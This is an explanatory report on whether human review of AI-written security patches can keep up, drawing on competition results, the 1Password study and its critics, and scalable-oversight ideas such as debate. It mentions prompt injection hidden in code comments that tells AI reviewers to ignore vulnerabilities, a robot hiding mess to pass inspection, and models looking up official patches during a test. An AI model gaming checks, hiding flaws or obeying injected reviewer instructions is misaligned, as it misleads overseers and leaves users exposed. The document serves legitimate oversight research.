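# Whether human review of AI security fixes can keep pace with rising model capability

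## What reviewing an AI security fix involves

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit, such as reading private files or making a server hang. A fix, or patch, is a change to the source code meant to remove the vulnerability without changing the program's intended behavior. Programmers have long reviewed one another's fixes before accepting them, because a bad fix can leave the vulnerability in place or break the program. AI systems now find many vulnerabilities and also write fixes for them. A machine fix is a fix that an AI system wrote, whether or not a person edited it later, and it needs the same review as any other fix.

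The amount of work reviewers have to judge has grown very fast. The public CVE register, where vendors and researchers record vulnerabilities, gained 47,801 entries in 2025 and 109,348 between January and 5 December 2026, based on monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (Epoch AI, 2026). Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes on one day in October 2026, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). By 10 November its total for the year had passed 5,100, and the company credits AI with helping to find and fix so many bugs (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

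### From a reported flaw to a released repair

A repair starts when a person or an AI system notices the flaw, and this step now takes little effort. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and many other open-source projects, has published advice for its maintainers, the people who can accept changes into a project. It suggests having a model rank source files by how likely they are to contain vulnerabilities, then examine the files one at a time. Each finding should come with a proof of concept, which is an input or program that shows the vulnerability is real by triggering it.

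The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. Triaging a single report can take hours or days. Much depends on what the software is supposed to guard against. For example, if a program already needs administrator rights to run, its ability to do what an administrator can do is not a vulnerability. Proofs of concept can also mislead. CNCF describes models that write code resembling the target and then attack that code, which doesn't show that the target is vulnerable. A report that passes triage should reach the code's owner with a clear explanation, a working proof of concept and a severity rating.

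The owner then writes the fix or has an AI system write it. Under CNCF's rule, the developer who submits the code is responsible for it either way.

The AI Cyber Challenge shows how AI systems write security fixes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing vulnerabilities in open-source software with no human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code of all seven and found the same loop in each. The system generates a change, checks it, feeds any failure back to the model and tries again. Four of the seven had a separate component to look for the root cause, the mistake in the code that makes the vulnerability possible. The root cause can be far from the line where the program crashes.

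The checks inside that loop are automatic. The system builds the program, replays the proof of concept to see whether it still works, and runs the project's test suite, which developers keep to catch breakage. One finalist skipped the test suite. Two finalists also briefly fuzzed the repaired program, feeding it many mutated inputs, and three had a language model judge whether the fix was genuine.

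In an ordinary project, a person then reads the change alongside the surrounding code and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. If the change is accepted, the project releases a new version and users install it. Attackers can also use the release to find where the flaw was. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers found hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit the bugs behind them. An incomplete fix therefore helps attackers find the part of the flaw that is still open.

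### What a reviewer must establish

Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, asks that a fix remove the vulnerability fully, introduce no other vulnerability and leave the system's functions alone. For a reviewer, that comes to three things to establish:

1. The root cause is gone on every path, meaning every route that execution can take to the faulty code.
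2. Nothing new is exploitable.
3. Intended behaviour survives.

Machine fixes fail on each of these. *ContraFix* (2026), which presents an AI repair system, includes a fix that blocked the exact route the proof of concept took but left several sibling functions unprotected, even though they updated the same table and relied on the same rule about the file format. Zhang and colleagues found another failure when they ran two repair agents of their own choosing on the competition's vulnerabilities. One project, Mongoose, compiles from a single merged copy of its source, but its crash reports point to the separate original files. The agents patched the original files and missed the merged copy.

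New bugs can be very small. In one fix from the same experiments, an extra "break" statement made part of the program's encoding logic unreachable. In another, the agent deleted a call that frees memory, so the program leaked it. People make this kind of mistake as well. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch, describes a human fix that added a check on a device name. The check created a new vulnerability, which a later patch closed.

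A patch can stop an attack by breaking the program. *DeepDiff* (2026) gives the example of a naive patch that rejects all inputs. Real cases are subtler, as when the ContraFix system blocked one malicious input by adding a check that three header fields were all on the current line, but the check also rejected legal headers that spread over several lines. In an image library, an agent's fix stopped a crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels.

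A plausible but wrong fix is one that passes the available tests yet leaves the flaw open, adds another, or breaks intended behaviour. The word "plausible" comes from research on automated repair, where it describes a patch that stops the proof of concept and passes the functional tests (*PatchIsland*, 2026). The competition's organisers also validated the submitted patches by hand after the event. This was warranted because, in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, experts rejected more than a third of the fixes that had passed every automatic check.

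### A parser that never stops

An invented example shows how such a fix gets through review. A parser is the part of a program that reads a file and works out its structure. Suppose the file format allows comments, which the parser must skip, and each comment runs until a closing mark.

```
skip_comment(file):
    c = next_char(file)
    while c != CLOSING_MARK:
        c = next_char(file)
```

Once the file has run out, `next_char` returns `END_OF_FILE` on every call. The proof of concept is a file an attacker could supply, containing a comment that never closes. The loop never reaches a closing mark, so it runs forever and the program hangs.

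One fix puts a hard-coded limit on the number of iterations:

```
    n = 0
    while c != CLOSING_MARK and n < 10000:
        c = next_char(file)
        n = n + 1
```

Another repairs the loop's exit condition:

```
    while c != CLOSING_MARK and c != END_OF_FILE:
        c = next_char(file)
    if c == END_OF_FILE:
        reject the file as malformed
```

| Check | Iteration limit | Repaired exit condition |
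|---|---|---|
| Build | Passes | Passes |
| Replay of the proof of concept | Passes: the program stops | Passes: the program stops |
| Existing test suite, with short comments only | Passes | Passes |
| Extra test: valid file with a 12,000-character comment | Fails: the parser skips only part of the comment | Passes |
| Extra test: an unclosed comment must give an error | Fails: the parser accepts the broken file | Passes |

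The top three rows are the usual automatic checks, which don't distinguish between the two fixes. The checks in the bottom two rows do, but somebody has to think of them. A reviewer needs to know two things to think of those checks, or to reject the limit just by reading it. The first is that the format sets no maximum length for a comment, and the changed lines don't show this. The second is what the calling code does next. With the limit in place, the parser resumes in the middle of a long comment and treats the rest of it as content. An attacker could hide something there that another program, perhaps a virus scanner, would skip as a comment. The limit therefore breaks intended behaviour and may well create a new vulnerability. It also leaves the original mistake in place, because the function still cannot detect the end of a file.

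Even the good fix is only good if no other function contains the same faulty loop. The reviewer has to go and look.

This mistake is common. Zhang and colleagues report that agents faced with hangs often inserted "a hard-coded iteration limit" without fixing the cause of the infinite loop. Their cases come from libraries that read PDF and Office files. They also describe fixes to Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, in which agents confused the length a packet declares with the length the program has verified. Someone who did not know that the code keeps the two lengths separate would have trouble spotting the error.

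Some wrong fixes can be caught without an expert. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) discusses CVE-2018-17201, a loop with an unreachable exit condition in code that reads input files. The developers fixed it by adding an "if" statement that raises an error and leaves the loop. Changing one operator in that statement, from "<" to "==", undoes the repair. A tired reviewer could miss the change, but the program would hang as soon as someone reran the proof of concept. Automatic checks are very good at catching a fix that does nothing, but much worse at catching one that works only on the input everybody has tried.

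### Checking a finding and checking a fix

Triage and the review of fixes need quite different evidence, though people often talk about "human review" as if they were one job. To report a flaw is to claim that some input does harm, and one proof of concept that works against the real program largely settles that claim. A fix is correct only if no input can still exploit the flaw and everything else still works. No finite set of tests covers every input, which is why Wheeler insists that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

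We can therefore learn little about one job from figures about the other. The CVE counts above are counts of findings. A project overwhelmed by false reports may have no hard fixes to judge, and perfect triage doesn't prevent a project from accepting bad fixes. However, the load does move from triage to later stages. CNCF reports that many projects are stuck at triage, while Kubernetes, which has more developed procedures, has a large volume in triage and is also starting to get stuck on developing and releasing fixes.

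### Two meanings of keeping pace

Whether reviewers can keep pace depends partly on how many fixes they can judge in a given time. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* identifies people as the constraint, because AI can find more flaws than analysts can verify, coordinate and patch. The CVE register passed the forecast in its title months before the end of the year. In the competition experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested two agents. One agent's attempts on 63 vulnerabilities cost about $222, but cross-checking its fixes then took a person-week of expert time.

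The other part is discernment, the share of wrong fixes that a reviewer recognises as wrong. A wrong fix that a reviewer accepts is an escaped error. Discernment has to be measured alongside the number of good fixes rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 per cent on discernment and leave every vulnerability open.

Suppose 100 fixes arrive each week and 20 of them are wrong. One team reads all 100 and catches 10 of the wrong ones. It has no backlog, but it lets the other 10 into the software every week. Another team reads 40, including 8 wrong ones, and catches all 8. Its backlog grows by 60 a week, and the flaws those fixes were meant to repair stay open. Hiring more reviewers of the same skill would help the second team keep up, but it would do little for the first if the new reviewers have the same gaps in knowledge as the current ones.

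Backlogs are also much easier to notice than errors that reviewers miss. A project can count the fixes awaiting review at any time, but it learns of a missed error only when someone runs into it, and that person may be an attacker. More capable models plausibly strain both throughput and discernment, because they produce more fixes and the mistakes that remain in those fixes may be harder to see.

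Judging whether an AI's security fix is sound is one case of a broader problem that AI safety researchers study as scalable oversight. They develop methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work those people could not do, or could not fully check, unaided. An expert can still check many security fixes unaided, but a maintainer who does not know the relevant file format or protocol already needs help with some of them.

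## Three answers: keep a person on every fix, automate the check, or assist the reviewer

When a project's maintainers can't judge all the fixes they receive, or only half understand some of them, the project can respond in three ways. It can accept delays and require a qualified person to judge every fix. It can have AI systems check the fixes and involve people only for exceptions. Or it can have a person decide, using AI to point out possible faults. Many defenders of these answers were writing about code review or AI oversight in general, so some of their arguments need adapting to apply to security fixes.

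### A qualified person judges every fix

Most people who want a person to review every fix also want projects to use AI. In CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), engineers from Google, Microsoft and elsewhere encourage maintainers to consider using AI to write fixes and tests, as long as they always review the results carefully. They also ask outside reporters to have a person check the finding, the proof of concept and the suggested fix before submitting them. An outside fix should therefore get two human reviews, one from the reporter and one from the project.

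In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) apply "trust, but verify" to whatever a model produces before a project merges it. The software company 1Password reached a similar position after an experiment in which about three quarters of AI-generated fixes for six complex vulnerabilities fell short. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) also passes on advice from Anthropic, which made one of the models in the experiment. Anthropic advises developers to verify fixes by running them as well as inspecting them, and to keep domain experts as the final reviewers while models remain at their current level.

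Much of the case rests on unwritten knowledge. The format's rule on comment length, which decided the parser example, might appear in a public specification, but only maintainers know many other facts, such as which odd behaviour a large customer relies on. Google Cloud warns that source code rarely conveys everything a business intends. Some organisations let models search their wikis, design documents and issue trackers for the missing information, but these sources are often out of date or contradict one another.

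Wheeler compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write a lot of straightforward code but struggle to apply local context. CNCF expects maintainers to get better fixes from a model than outsiders do, because maintainers know the codebase. It also warns outsiders that the final fix may not resemble the one they sent. Aniszczyk and colleagues make the same point about risk, since an outsider, human or machine, doesn't know how an organisation has configured the software or what data sits next to it. They conclude that using AI well takes more expertise.

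The case also rests on the harm one bad fix can do. Unlike a bad feature, which only annoys people, a bad security fix persuades them that they are safe. They upgrade, the project closes the report, and everyone downstream has to upgrade again if the flaw resurfaces. A fix can also introduce a new flaw. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe models that recommend nonexistent software packages so consistently that attackers register the invented names and fill the packages with malicious code. A fix that pulled in such a package could close the original vulnerability while adding the attacker's code to the program.

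CNCF's rule makes the submitting developer accountable for the fix, and people who are accountable for a change will probably read it more carefully. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers' public writing, reports the argument that reviews improve when a team stops accepting "the AI did it" as an excuse. Accountability also gives the project someone who can explain or withdraw the change if something breaks months later. Companies have a legal reason too. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have little time to report and repair vulnerabilities and face steep fines, and they remain liable even if a model wrote the fix.

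But a maintainer can sign for a fix without understanding it, so this view requires a reviewer who is qualified as well as accountable. It is also unclear whether a developer who asks an agent for a fix counts as its reviewer. In an analysis of GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1 per cent of agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 per cent. If the developer who instructs the agent is really the author, nobody else reviewed about two in five of the agent-written changes.

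Some of these reasons could stop applying as models improve. Wheeler limits his warning to the AI models of 2026, and Anthropic's advice carries a similar condition. If models stopped making mistakes that experts catch, the argument from error rates would no longer hold. The arguments from unwritten knowledge and accountability would hold up much longer, because a better model would still lack what the maintainers never wrote down and couldn't be held accountable for the result.

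### AI systems do the checking and people handle exceptions

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that projects should stop requiring people to inspect every change. Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published the paper in June. It covers all kinds of code changes and draws on existing research rather than a new experiment.

Monperrus first claims that AI agents can serve every goal of code review more cheaply than people can. Those goals are to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge through the team and keep everyone aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus cites studies at Microsoft which found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep errors of logic. A person usually reads the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, the test suite, the documentation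 and the history of every function involved. It can also test a suspected defect by writing a fix and running it. For security, it can check for each known class of vulnerability in turn, while a busy developer checks for the ones that come to mind. Agents can also spread knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation with every change.

Monperrus argues that the arrangement most organisations have adopted, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it, is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, coherent code containing a subtle error that only shows up if someone runs the full tests or traces the data through the program. Checking that thoroughly by hand takes too much effort, so the reviewer sees clean code and passing tests, and approves. The approval becomes a formality, and the team is worse off than it thinks because it believes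 someone has checked. Agents also let each developer produce more changes while the number of reviewers stays the same, so the queue grows, and the pressure to clear it makes each review less thorough.

The last claim concerns cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, and authors routinely wait more than a day for useful comments. Those costs stay roughly constant while agents leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. Monperrus doesn't put this in symbols, but it comes to a simple inequality. Let *e* be the chance that a change is wrong and has got past the agents, *h* the share of such errors that a human reviewer would catch, *L* the loss from one escaped error and *c* the cost of one human review. Human review is worth paying for when

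*e* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs $200 and a reviewer catches half of what the agents miss (*h* = 0.5). If 2 per cent of changes are wrong and get past the agents, review pays for itself when a missed error would cost more than $20,000. If better agents cut that rate to 0.2 per cent, the threshold rises to $200,000. If review is a formality and the reviewer approves everything, *h* is zero and no loss is large enough to justify the review.

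The inequality also explains why Monperrus keeps some exceptions, since *L* can be enormous. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, code in regulated systems where the law requires a named person, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Everything else would go through an automatic gate that combines test coverage, security scans and the agents' own reports. A person would step in when an agent reported uncertainty or a change crossed a set risk threshold.

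Monperrus lists bug fixes among the routine changes that agents can approve alone, but keeps human review for security-critical paths in regulated systems, so it isn't obvious which rule applies to a security fix. A fix to a hospital's login system would clearly go to a person, but a fix to a small image library probably wouldn't, even though many programs may depend on it.

One objection to AI review is that the reviewer may silently approve a defect that a person would at least have doubted. Monperrus proposes running several independent AI reviewers, perhaps built on different models, requiring all of them to agree, and teaching them to answer "I don't know". Another objection is that a model will overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. Monperrus suggests using models that specialise in security for the sign-off.

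Extra reviewers help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three AI reviewers misses 10 per cent of wrong fixes. If their misses are unrelated, only one wrong fix in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same ones, one in ten still gets past. Requiring all three to agree also blocks some good fixes. If each reviewer objects to 10 per cent of good fixes, and those objections are unrelated, 27 per cent of good fixes will be blocked and need someone to sort them out.

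Monperrus accepts that current rules on legal responsibility assume a human decision-maker, and that automatic approval leaves a gap when a change causes harm. Monperrus proposes governing agents like other automatic quality checks and sending doubtful cases to people. The largest concession is on deliberate attacks. Somebody submitting a change can hide instructions in a comment or a variable name that tell the AI reviewer to ignore a vulnerability. Researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody has a complete defence. This is a serious gap for open-source projects because they accept fixes from strangers.

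### AI helps the reviewer find the faults

The idea that people could supervise more work than they can fully check is older than coding agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans offices. Its work should satisfy someone who inspected the office for hours, but nobody can do that after every clean. Training therefore has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that one by hiding the mess under a rug. They suggested using a few thorough inspections to learn when the quick checks are reliable. For a security fix, replaying the proof of concept is a quick check. An expert could study a sample of fixes in depth to learn which kinds tend to pass the replay and still be wrong, and then read only those kinds in full.

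*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem differently, as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Under that definition, reviewers may lack the ability to judge a fix as well as the time.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed splitting up tasks that are too large for any one person to take in, such as managing the security of a large computer network. A human expert breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers until it can produce them directly. With the improved model's help, the expert can take on slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

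For the parser, the question "is this fix correct?" would become several smaller ones. Can a valid comment be longer than 10,000 characters? What does the calling code do when the function returns? Does any other function contain the same loop? A reviewer could check each answer against a small part of the code or specification. But the reviewer still has to think of the right questions, and some problems may not split up this way. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues couldn't settle either point, because they used five toy problems and a hand-written algorithm in place of the person.

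*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using an opponent to find the weak points in an AI system's answer. Two AI systems state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

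One proven flaw is enough to win the debate, so the debaters pursue a single point of dispute until it is simple enough for the judge to decide without following the whole case. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater names the first faulty step, the other defends it, and they continue until they disagree about one small inference that the judge can check. If each round halves the part in dispute, an argument with 1,000 steps takes only about ten rounds.

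They also give a mathematical version, in which a simple program *H* replaces the person and answers yes or no. If *H* can only check answers that someone hands it, it can deal with the class of problems known as NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once you have them. A debate with two moves can deal with statements of the form

∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which means that, for question *q*, there is an answer *x* that survives every possible objection *y*. With more moves, debate reaches a class called PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. It assumes perfect debaters, and a person is not a program.

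A security fix fits the two-move form well. Let *q* be the vulnerability, *x* the fix and *y* any input to the repaired program. The fix must work for every *y*, but a competing AI system can search for one that defeats it, so the reviewer only has to judge that one. For the iteration limit, the objection would be the valid file with a 12,000-character comment. If the system defending the fix claimed that the format caps comments at 10,000 characters, the reviewer could check that claim against one sentence of the specification. A maintainer could therefore decide which system is right even if they would never have thought of the test themselves.

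It is less clear what to conclude when the opponent finds nothing. In the original proposal, the judge could treat an unrefuted argument as reliable proof. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) sets a lower bar, counting debate as useful if judges know how unsure to be and debaters can't exploit the judges' confidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility that a persuasive falsehood might win on questions where misleading arguments are available, and Irving and colleagues worry that judges may favour what they already believe.

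Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who study coding tools, reach a similar view for more practical reasons. In *Position*, they want agents to give people evidence they can check, in whatever form suits the task. They define verifiability as how closely people's verdicts on an agent's work agree with the truth, so developers can measure and improve it. They point out that tests written by the same AI system as the code are not independent evidence, because someone has to check the tests as well. They argue that even if AI soon takes over coding, people will still have to specify and evaluate the work, because some decisions depend on information that only a particular person has.

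The theory deals much more with difficulty than with volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production. Its authors also know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code. Irving and colleagues did suggest saving human time by training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. A project that did this for most of its fixes would be close to the arrangement Monperrus wants.

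### How developers divide

In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how these arguments play out among working programmers. They analysed 3,100 documents drawn at random from a much larger collection of articles, blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. AI models labelled the claims in each document, and the researchers used the labels to map 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. The map is a theory for others to test. It doesn't show how many developers hold each view, and the documents over-represent early adopters and companies with something to sell. They also cover code review in general, where a mistake usually does less harm than in a security fix.

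Developers mostly complain that agents produce code faster than people can review it. Some say they skim the code, or check it less carefully because it looks tidy, as Monperrus predicts. Others have become more suspicious and read every line as if an overconfident junior colleague had written it, which catches more errors but takes longer. A developer who says AI has sped up review and one who says it has made review a formality may both be describing their own teams correctly.

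People disagree most sharply about how automated review affects code quality and security. Supporters say it catches real defects when it has enough context, including some that span several files. According to one document, a commercial AI reviewer found about 82 per cent of planted bugs. Critics say such tools flag style issues and miss the problems that matter, such as errors that appear only when a system is busy. They also complain of false alarms, such as a confident warning about an attack that the code already prevents.

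Developers also disagree about policy. Requiring human approval for every change tends to slow everything down. A risk-based policy is a compromise in which people approve only the important changes and automatic checks handle the rest. This resembles Monperrus's proposal, but it leaves security fixes to people. One document in the sample calls for a human to write any code that touches security or authentication, and for a lead engineer to review it.

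Many also worry that reviewers will come to know the code less well. Someone who skims a change doesn't learn how the code works, so they are less able to judge the next one. Agarwal and colleagues call this gap in understanding comprehension debt. Automated review can widen it because nobody reads the code. Assisted review may widen it too, since developers who leave the details to AI and concentrate on intent and design can lose their understanding of the code even while reviewing attentively.

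Projects seem to have moved back towards human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written changes merged by GitHub projects had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14 per cent, about the same as for human-written changes. They also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers of agent code approve more and comment less over time. The two findings are compatible, because more changes may be getting a human reader while each reader pays less attention. Approval counts don't show whether a reviewer read the change carefully or approved it out of habit.

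### The facts in dispute

Each view needs different things to be true about fixes, reviewers and AI systems.

| Question | A person on every fix | Automated checking | Assisted reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often are machine fixes wrong? | Often enough to justify reading each one | Rarely, once other agents have checked them | Faults may be common if AI can point them out |
| What does it take to judge a fix? | Knowledge of the project that AI lacks | Code, tests and documents that an agent can read | Enough knowledge to settle one objection |
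| Do AI reviewers miss the errors that AI writers make? | Often | Seldom, if the reviewers are specialised or varied | At least one critic must notice the error |
| Are there enough qualified reviewers? | Yes, or projects can wait for them | No, except for a few high-risk changes | Yes, if assistance makes less expert people good enough |

The views also make different predictions about what happens as models improve. If every fix needs a qualified person, errors should become rarer, but experts should keep finding some that every machine check missed, and these should increasingly involve things nobody wrote down. A long run of fixes in which careful experts found nothing to add would be strong evidence against this view, although someone might still have to sign off on fixes for legal reasons.

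Monperrus's argument implies that human review will become close to useless for most changes, and that projects which insist on it will have longer queues and shallower reviews. There should be fewer exceptions as agents gain access to more of a project's requirements. It would count against this view if experts kept rejecting a steady share of the fixes that several AI reviewers had approved, because that would suggest the AI reviewers share blind spots that greater capability doesn't remove.

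In assisted review, one AI system writes the fix and another argues against it, so progress in AI improves both. If Irving and colleagues are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie, reviewers' verdicts should become more accurate as the systems improve, even on code the reviewers couldn't judge alone. If they are wrong, stronger models will defend bad fixes more convincingly, and reviewers who rely on those arguments will make more mistakes.

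## How often machine fixes are wrong, and whether better models change that

A project deciding how much review to give machine fixes needs to know how many are still wrong after passing its tests. This is hard to measure because the tests have already missed those errors. Some researchers had experts read the fixes, some used AI models as graders, and others ran the repaired programs on many more inputs. The error rates they found range from about one in six to nearly three in four. Much of that spread comes from which bugs they chose and what they counted as wrong.

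### The AI Cyber Challenge, then and now

The 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge final allow the clearest comparison over time, because researchers have tested both 2025 and 2026 agents on them. The organisers wrote most of these vulnerabilities by hand so that models couldn't have seen the fixes in training.

Zhang and colleagues ran two agents outside the competition: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes a patch. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a crash report and a working proof of concept, so they didn't have to find the bug. Claude Code produced 53 fixes that passed every automatic check, and experts judged 20 of them wrong (38 per cent). MultiRetrieval produced 57 such fixes, and experts judged 26 wrong (46 per cent).

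Many of the correct fixes were standard repairs, such as adding a missing bounds check where the crash report directly identified the mistake. The wrong ones were often nearly right. One fix hardened an XML parser but left out a critical security setting. Another was meant to stop a malicious archive from writing files outside its own folder, but it rewrote the archive's relative links as absolute paths when it should only have checked where they led.

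The best competing systems did better than Claude Code. Of the fixes submitted by the winner, Atlantis, 16 per cent were wrong, compared with 21 per cent for the runner-up, Buttercup. A third system submitted no wrong fixes, probably because it filtered them strictly and happened to patch easier bugs. For two others, more than two thirds of the fixes were wrong, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects. The more accurate systems tended to replay several proofs of concept for each bug, fuzz the repaired program briefly or have a model criticise the fix. Extra checking therefore seems to help a lot, but the comparison with Claude Code is loose because these systems also chose which fixes to submit.

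Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, has since repeated the experiment with newer agents. Its *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of four agent frameworks and five models current in February 2026. Each agent had three attempts per crash and saw the error output after a failure. Team members then reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand.

| Outcome on the 63 vulnerabilities | Claude Code with an early-2025 model | Best configuration, February 2026 |
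|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 33 | About 45 |
| Passed every automatic check but wrong | 20 | About 11 |
| No fix that passed | 10 | About 7 |
| Wrong share of passing fixes | 38% | About 20% |

The error rate of the best agent roughly halved in a year. The weakest configuration got about 36 right, and about 40 per cent of its passing fixes were wrong, making it no more reliable than Claude Code was in 2025. The choice of model mattered more than the framework around it. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance. Zhang worked on both studies, so the standard for a wrong fix probably stayed the same, but the two results aren't independent.

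The team found 145 wrong fixes and sorted them by type, counting some under more than one. The largest group, 55 fixes, changed or broke normal behaviour. For instance, several agents added the right check for a missing value but also made the function return early and skip the rest of its work. In 38 cases the agent treated the symptom and left the root cause, and in 28 it added a guard that was too weak or incomplete. In a smaller group, the agent chose the wrong defence. One bug was a variant of the Log4j vulnerability, in which a logging library can be made to look up an attacker's address. The correct fix is to disable those lookups, but many agents allowed them for certain protocols.

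The errors fell on only 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, so agents tended to go wrong on the same bugs, though not all of them did every time. When the team gave an AI model several agents' passing fixes and asked it to pick the best, its choices matched or beat the best single agent. Choosing among three fixes worked about as well as choosing among ten, but choosing can't help when every candidate is wrong.

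### The 1Password study and the dispute over it

The competition's bugs were chosen for variety more than difficulty. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, an August 2026 study for 1Password, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet sought out difficult bugs. They picked six serious vulnerabilities that had become public that spring and whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. One let an ordinary user take control of a Linux machine, and another let an attacker run code on an Exim mail server.

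They used two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each vulnerability they wrote nine prompts and set up three working environments, and each model made 20 attempts at every combination. That gave 6,480 fixes. They excluded 400 because the model appeared to have gone looking for the official patch, and graded the other 6,080:

- 26.0 per cent were clean, meaning that they closed the vulnerability and did no other damage.
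- 20.1 per cent closed it but changed unrelated behaviour.
- 53.9 per cent left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both.

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67 per cent. Prompts with carefully checked, correct guidance raised the rate of clean fixes only to 31 per cent, and prompts with wrong guidance cut it to 15 per cent. Of the fixes that closed the vulnerability, 1Password considered more than a third fragile. In the Spring AI framework, user input could reach a component that executes any expression it receives. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the input when they should have replaced the component with a restricted one.

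The two models also graded the fixes, and the study averaged their grades for each one. When people checked a sample, their verdict matched the automated grade 65.9 per cent of the time. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a very hostile critique, highlights a case that the researchers themselves had reported. The official Linux fix contained an off-by-one error (a limit that is wrong by one), which the kernel's maintainers later corrected. The same error appeared in 248 of the 783 machine fixes for that bug, and the graders caught it in 24 of those. The graders also passed many Chromium fixes that had only moved the flaw to another part of the code. Both grading mistakes made the fixes look better than they were.

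In September, Trail of Bits (2026), the security company that built Buttercup, published *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, which argues that the study's headline figure makes AI look worse at ordinary repair work than it is. The company has a stake in this. It works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a project in which its engineers use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticised one of the project's fixes. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) points out that Trail of Bits was the previous employer of all three 1Password researchers. Hussain, who also used to work there, thinks the 1Password paper falls well short of research standards and notes that its "peer review" came from three people in the industry.

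Several of the objections concern the set-up:

- The clean rate ran from 3 per cent on one vulnerability to 60 per cent on another, so the average depends heavily on which six the researchers picked.
- Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix. They account for 22 per cent of the data.
- In 36 per cent of the trials, the agent couldn't build or run the code.
- Both models ran at their default reasoning effort, which was below the maximum.
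- Prompts that included an exploit told the agent to stop once its fix defeated it, but the graders then looked for other routes to the same flaw.

Trail of Bits reanalysed the published data, excluding the wrong-fix prompts and the trials that ruled out testing. Of the remaining 3,067 fixes, 2,634 (86 per cent) blocked the supplied exploit.

The 86 per cent and the 26 per cent can both be right because they measure different things. The 86 per cent is the share of fixes that stop one known attack, which Trail of Bits acknowledges doesn't make a repair complete. The 26 per cent is the share that close every known route and preserve the program's behaviour. The iteration limit in the parser example would count as a success by the first measure but not by the second.

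The two figures also cover different trials, but this explains only part of the gap. A clean rate of 26.0 per cent over 6,080 fixes means about 1,580 clean fixes. Even if all of them came from the 3,067 trials that Trail of Bits kept, only 52 per cent of the fixes in those trials would be clean. So at least a third of the fixes in these more favourable trials must have blocked the exploit without earning a clean grade. Leaving out the prompts with wrong guidance raises the overall clean rate only from 26 to about 29 per cent, so that guidance matters less than has been argued.

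The choice of bugs is the more serious problem. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the six-bug average at about nine percentage points, so six different bugs of similar difficulty could easily have given a clean rate of 15 or 40 per cent.

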